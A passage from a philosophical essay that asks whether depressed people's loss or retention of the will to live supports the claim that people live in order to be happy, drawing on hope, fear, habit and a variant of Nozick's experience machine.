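In each sum, the first number is how many people do not have depression and the second is how many do. The 18-point gap appears only because most of the unhappy people are also depressed, so we have to compare people who are equally depressed. When we do, much of the link between psychological pain and past suicide attempts disappears.

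The apple game and the experiments on escape also suggest separate routes, because neither low readiness to act nor a bias towards escape seems to depend entirely on how happy a person is at the time.

If depression causes unhappiness and the loss of self-protection separately, depressed people who stop protecting themselves are poor evidence for or against the happiness claim, because unhappiness may not be why they stopped. A hedonist who answers the objection this way can't also cite these people as proof that those who lose their happiness lose the wish to live.

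He also has to say what the second route damages. If depression can damage self-protection without going through pleasure and pain, then self-protection must depend partly on something else. He might answer that only the link between desire and action has broken, as it had in the father who longed to go to his son's wedding and couldn't get out of bed. This would explain why a depressed man stops cooking, but not why he begins to think about dying, since a person who can't act on his desires doesn't usually develop a new one.

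Reinforcement hedonists have a further reason to be careful, because Garson thinks a common cause could also undermine their view. For example, if depression weakens both pleasure and the strengthening of desire by disturbing the same dopamine signals, the loss of pleasure might play no part in the loss of desire.

### People who expect nothing and stay alive

Critics of the happiness claim usually point to suicide, but far more depressed people stay alive. Nobody knows how many of them expect no happiness at all. Those who expect none are a more direct problem for inferential hedonism than people who die by suicide, because on that view they have no reason to go on living. A hedonist can try to explain why they stay alive by appealing to hope, fear or habit.

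Hope is the most promising of these. In *The option value of life*, Burri uses a method from investment analysis to conclude, much as Becker and Posner do, that an uncertain future gives an unhappy person a reason to wait. Burri thinks this can be true even when a bright future looks very unlikely. Depressed people have even more reason to wait than this suggests, because their chances of recovery are usually much better than they think.

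But Burri's argument concerns what is sensible to do, and inferential hedonism is about what people actually believe. A woman may say she is certain she will never feel better and still keep every appointment with her doctor. She may have more hope than she admits, but we can't conclude this just because she goes, or we would again be inferring her expectations from her behaviour. It would be better to ask her every week how likely she thinks she is to feel even slightly better, and how much she wants to live. If her wish to live stayed strong while her hope fell almost to nothing, hope would be a poor explanation for it.

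Fear can explain why someone with suicidal thoughts doesn't act on them, and a hedonist can easily accept this because fear is unpleasant. But fear of death mostly arises when a person is in danger or thinking about dying, so it doesn't explain why she makes soup on a quiet afternoon. A person who stays alive only because dying frightens her also isn't living in order to be happy, so this explanation supports the broad claim about pleasure and pain but not the claim about happiness. It also gets little support from Tsai and colleagues' study, in which patients with less fear of pain and death were no more likely to attempt suicide.

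Habit explains the soup better. People can go on cooking, washing and locking the door at night without expecting anything from it, and a reinforcement hedonist can add that they formed these habits when life was more enjoyable. But severe depression often disrupts routines, and habit doesn't explain new decisions. A man who rings a crisis line for the first time, or asks to stay with his sister for a month, probably hopes for some relief.

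Hope, fear and habit could together explain many cases, so depressed people who survive are weaker evidence against hedonism than they first seem. Most of the remaining cases are people who stay alive for something or someone else. *Matters of life and death*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, gives the example of wanting to leave a large inheritance to one's descendants. Williams would have called this a categorical desire. A more common example is a father who stays alive because his children need him.

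A hedonist may say that such a father only wants to avoid guilt and worry. One way to test this is to adapt a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether people would spend their lives attached to a machine that gave them any pleasant experiences they liked. Garson calls Nozick's thought experiment the best-known problem for inferential hedonism. Suppose the father could choose between a future in which his children do well but he believes they are doing badly, and one in which the reverse is true. If he only wants to avoid guilt and worry, he should choose the second.

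Most parents would presumably choose the first future. The hedonist might answer that the father is avoiding the discomfort of choosing the second. But that discomfort would end as soon as he believed his children were well, while in the first future he would worry about them for the rest of his life. A man who cared only about his own feelings would accept the brief discomfort. If the father would not, he wants his children to do well for their own sake, and he can stay alive for them without expecting to feel better himself. With time and treatment, though, he probably will feel better.
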